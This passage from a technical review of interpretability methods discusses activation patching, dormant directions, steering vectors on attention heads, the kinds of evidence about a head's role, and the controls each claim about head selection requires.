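They found a real case in a task where the model has to complete a sentence with the right name. A direction in one MLP layer seemed to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. MLPs are especially prone to the problem because their last matrix maps a long vector to a shorter one. In LLaMA-7B it maps 11,008 numbers to 4,096, so at least 6,912 independent directions have no effect on the output. A head's output projection maps a short vector to a longer one and need not discard anything, but part of what it adds can still have no effect on later layers.

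Makelov and colleagues don't reject this kind of patching altogether. In the residual stream, they found a direction for the same information and confirmed its role with further experiments on the mechanism. They also showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to a rank-one edit. So an edit like ROME's can work by activating a dormant direction, even if the layer doesn't store the fact. This would explain what Hase and colleagues found.

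Wang and Veitch's edit is also rank-one, and it could work the same way. The vector $a$ could pick up information that the model never uses, and $b_h$ could write it along a direction that is dormant on ordinary text. They didn't test whether their edits do this.

### When no heads work

But trained vectors don't always succeed. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer with 3 million parameters to solve number puzzles in writing. In one puzzle, it has to reach 425 from 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75. Multiplying 6 by 75 leads to a dead end, and the model has to go back and try 10 × 50 − 75. It solved 71% of its test puzzles. Linear probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 by the end of the solution.

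Nwadike and colleagues then steered the model with mean differences, probe weights and vectors trained to make a correct final answer more likely. No setting they tested on attention heads fixed more than 5 of 256 puzzles. The mean difference fixed five and broke four, and the trained vector fixed five and broke three. Steering all 22 available heads along their probe weights fixed three and broke seven.

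They also compared random heads with heads chosen by how well the mean difference separated the two classes, a criterion close to AUROC. They tuned the steering strength separately for each group on validation puzzles. On 512 test puzzles, the selected heads had no consistent advantage over the random ones, and neither sign of the steering direction did consistently better than the other.

This experiment is weaker evidence about head selection than it seems, because comparing selected with random heads is informative only if the intervention works at some heads, and here it worked at none. The steering did change the length of the solutions and how often the model went back a step, so the heads do affect the output. But a fixed vector can't specify which numbers to combine, because that differs from puzzle to puzzle. Truthful answers to TruthfulQA may have more in common, such as scepticism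 towards popular claims. The timing is also unfavourable, since the probes are most accurate near the end of a solution, when the search is almost over.

### Four kinds of evidence about a head

Quirke separates four things that researchers might show about a head:

1. Necessity: knocking out the head damages the behaviour.
2. Decodability: a probe can read the relevant information from the head's output.
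3. Ablation reversal: after a knockout, putting the head's original output back on the same prompt repairs the damage.
4. Cross-prompt transfer: copying the head's output into a prompt that asks for a different computation makes the model perform the first computation instead.

Ranking heads by probe AUROC shows only that information can be decoded from them. Steering is closest to transfer, because it applies something measured on one set of texts to others.

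Quirke selected heads by knockout in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, on five kinds of simple task. Sums with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B looked like a favourable case, because knocking out the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875, compared with at most 0.486 on other tasks. The most important of the five passed the first three tests but not the fourth. The earlier comparison with a same-computation control showed that patching this head's output from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt carried over general context, not the instruction to add. The patch also raised the scores of impossible answers and answers in the wrong format.

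The table shows this head and four others that passed the first three tests. The third column gives the share of the knockout damage that Quirke repaired by restoring the head's output on the prompt's tokens. The last column gives the change in the log-probability of the answer that the copied computation should produce.

| Model and task | Layer and head (counted from 0) | Damage repaired | Effect of transfer |
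|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, clock times | 0, 0 | 82% | +1.209 (control +1.338) |
| Llama, properties of numbers | 0, 5 | 100% | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 8, 11 | 95% | −0.21 |
| Llama, comparing numbers | 6, 4 | 104% | −0.02 |
| Mistral, dates | 25, 12 | 102% | +0.001 |

Two of these heads are in the first layer, so it is unsurprising that the model depends on them and that they don't hold a computation. The later-layer heads are stronger examples.

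Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls in only roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and task. The test used 25 prompts per task, and most of the head results have no confidence intervals.

A failed transfer also doesn't prove that a head lacks the computation. To check that his method could detect a successful transfer, Quirke added a vector known to carry a task. It raised the success rate from 26.7% to 80.0% when the prompt left the task open, but it never worked when the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite. All the head transfers were of this harder kind, where the patch has to override an instruction.

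### Which control tests which claim

A successful intervention can support several claims, and each needs a different comparison.

| Claim | Control |
|---|---|
| The ranking finds better heads than chance for this kind of edit | Random heads from the whole model, each with its own vector |
| The ranking finds the right heads, and not only the right layers | Random heads from the same layers |
| The behaviour follows the direction, not the size of the disturbance | The same vector with its sign reversed |
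| This vector matters, and not just any change to these heads | A random direction of the same length in the same heads |
| Only these heads can produce the change | Random heads with vectors trained for them |
| A patch carries a computation, not general context | A patch from a prompt that needs the same computation |

Each claim needs its own control. Reversing the sign of the steering vector, for example, doesn't test the choice of heads, because a random head with a good vector could also pass that test.

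Comparing selected heads with random heads from the whole model can make a ranking look better than it is. If the middle layers are the best place to steer, any method that picks heads there will beat random heads spread over all layers. Drawing the random heads from the same layers as the selected ones removes this advantage. In *Look at Where You Think* (2026), which studies models that reason about images, zeroing four selected heads reduced performance by 13.2 percentage points more than zeroing four random heads from the same layers. This comparison supports the claim that the model depends on those particular heads.

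The same control can give a different result for steering. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) compares several ways of choosing heads in models that process images and text. Knockouts distinguished the methods, but steering didn't. At the usual strength, none of the selected sets steered better than random sets from the same layers, with p-values from 0.14 to 1. The set whose knockout hurt performance most scored 0.148 for steering, and its random counterparts averaged 0.147.

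The random sets in that study also varied widely. For a single selection method, the scores of 20 random sets from the same layers differed by up to 1.1, so a comparison with only one of them could have made the selected heads look excellent or useless. Random heads varied similarly in Sankaranarayanan and colleagues' comparison. Outscoring every random set is significant at the 5% level only if there are at least 19 of them, and the steering strength has to be tuned separately for each set.

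Even with good controls, an edit may work in an unintended way. *Inherited Heads* (2026) describes an edit that makes a model attend more to one segment of a recording. Only 17% of the attention the segment gained came from the other five segments, while 42% came from the prompt tokens and 41% from the attention sink, a position that absorbs attention the heads don't use elsewhere. The edit would look completely successful if only the attention on the target segment were measured.
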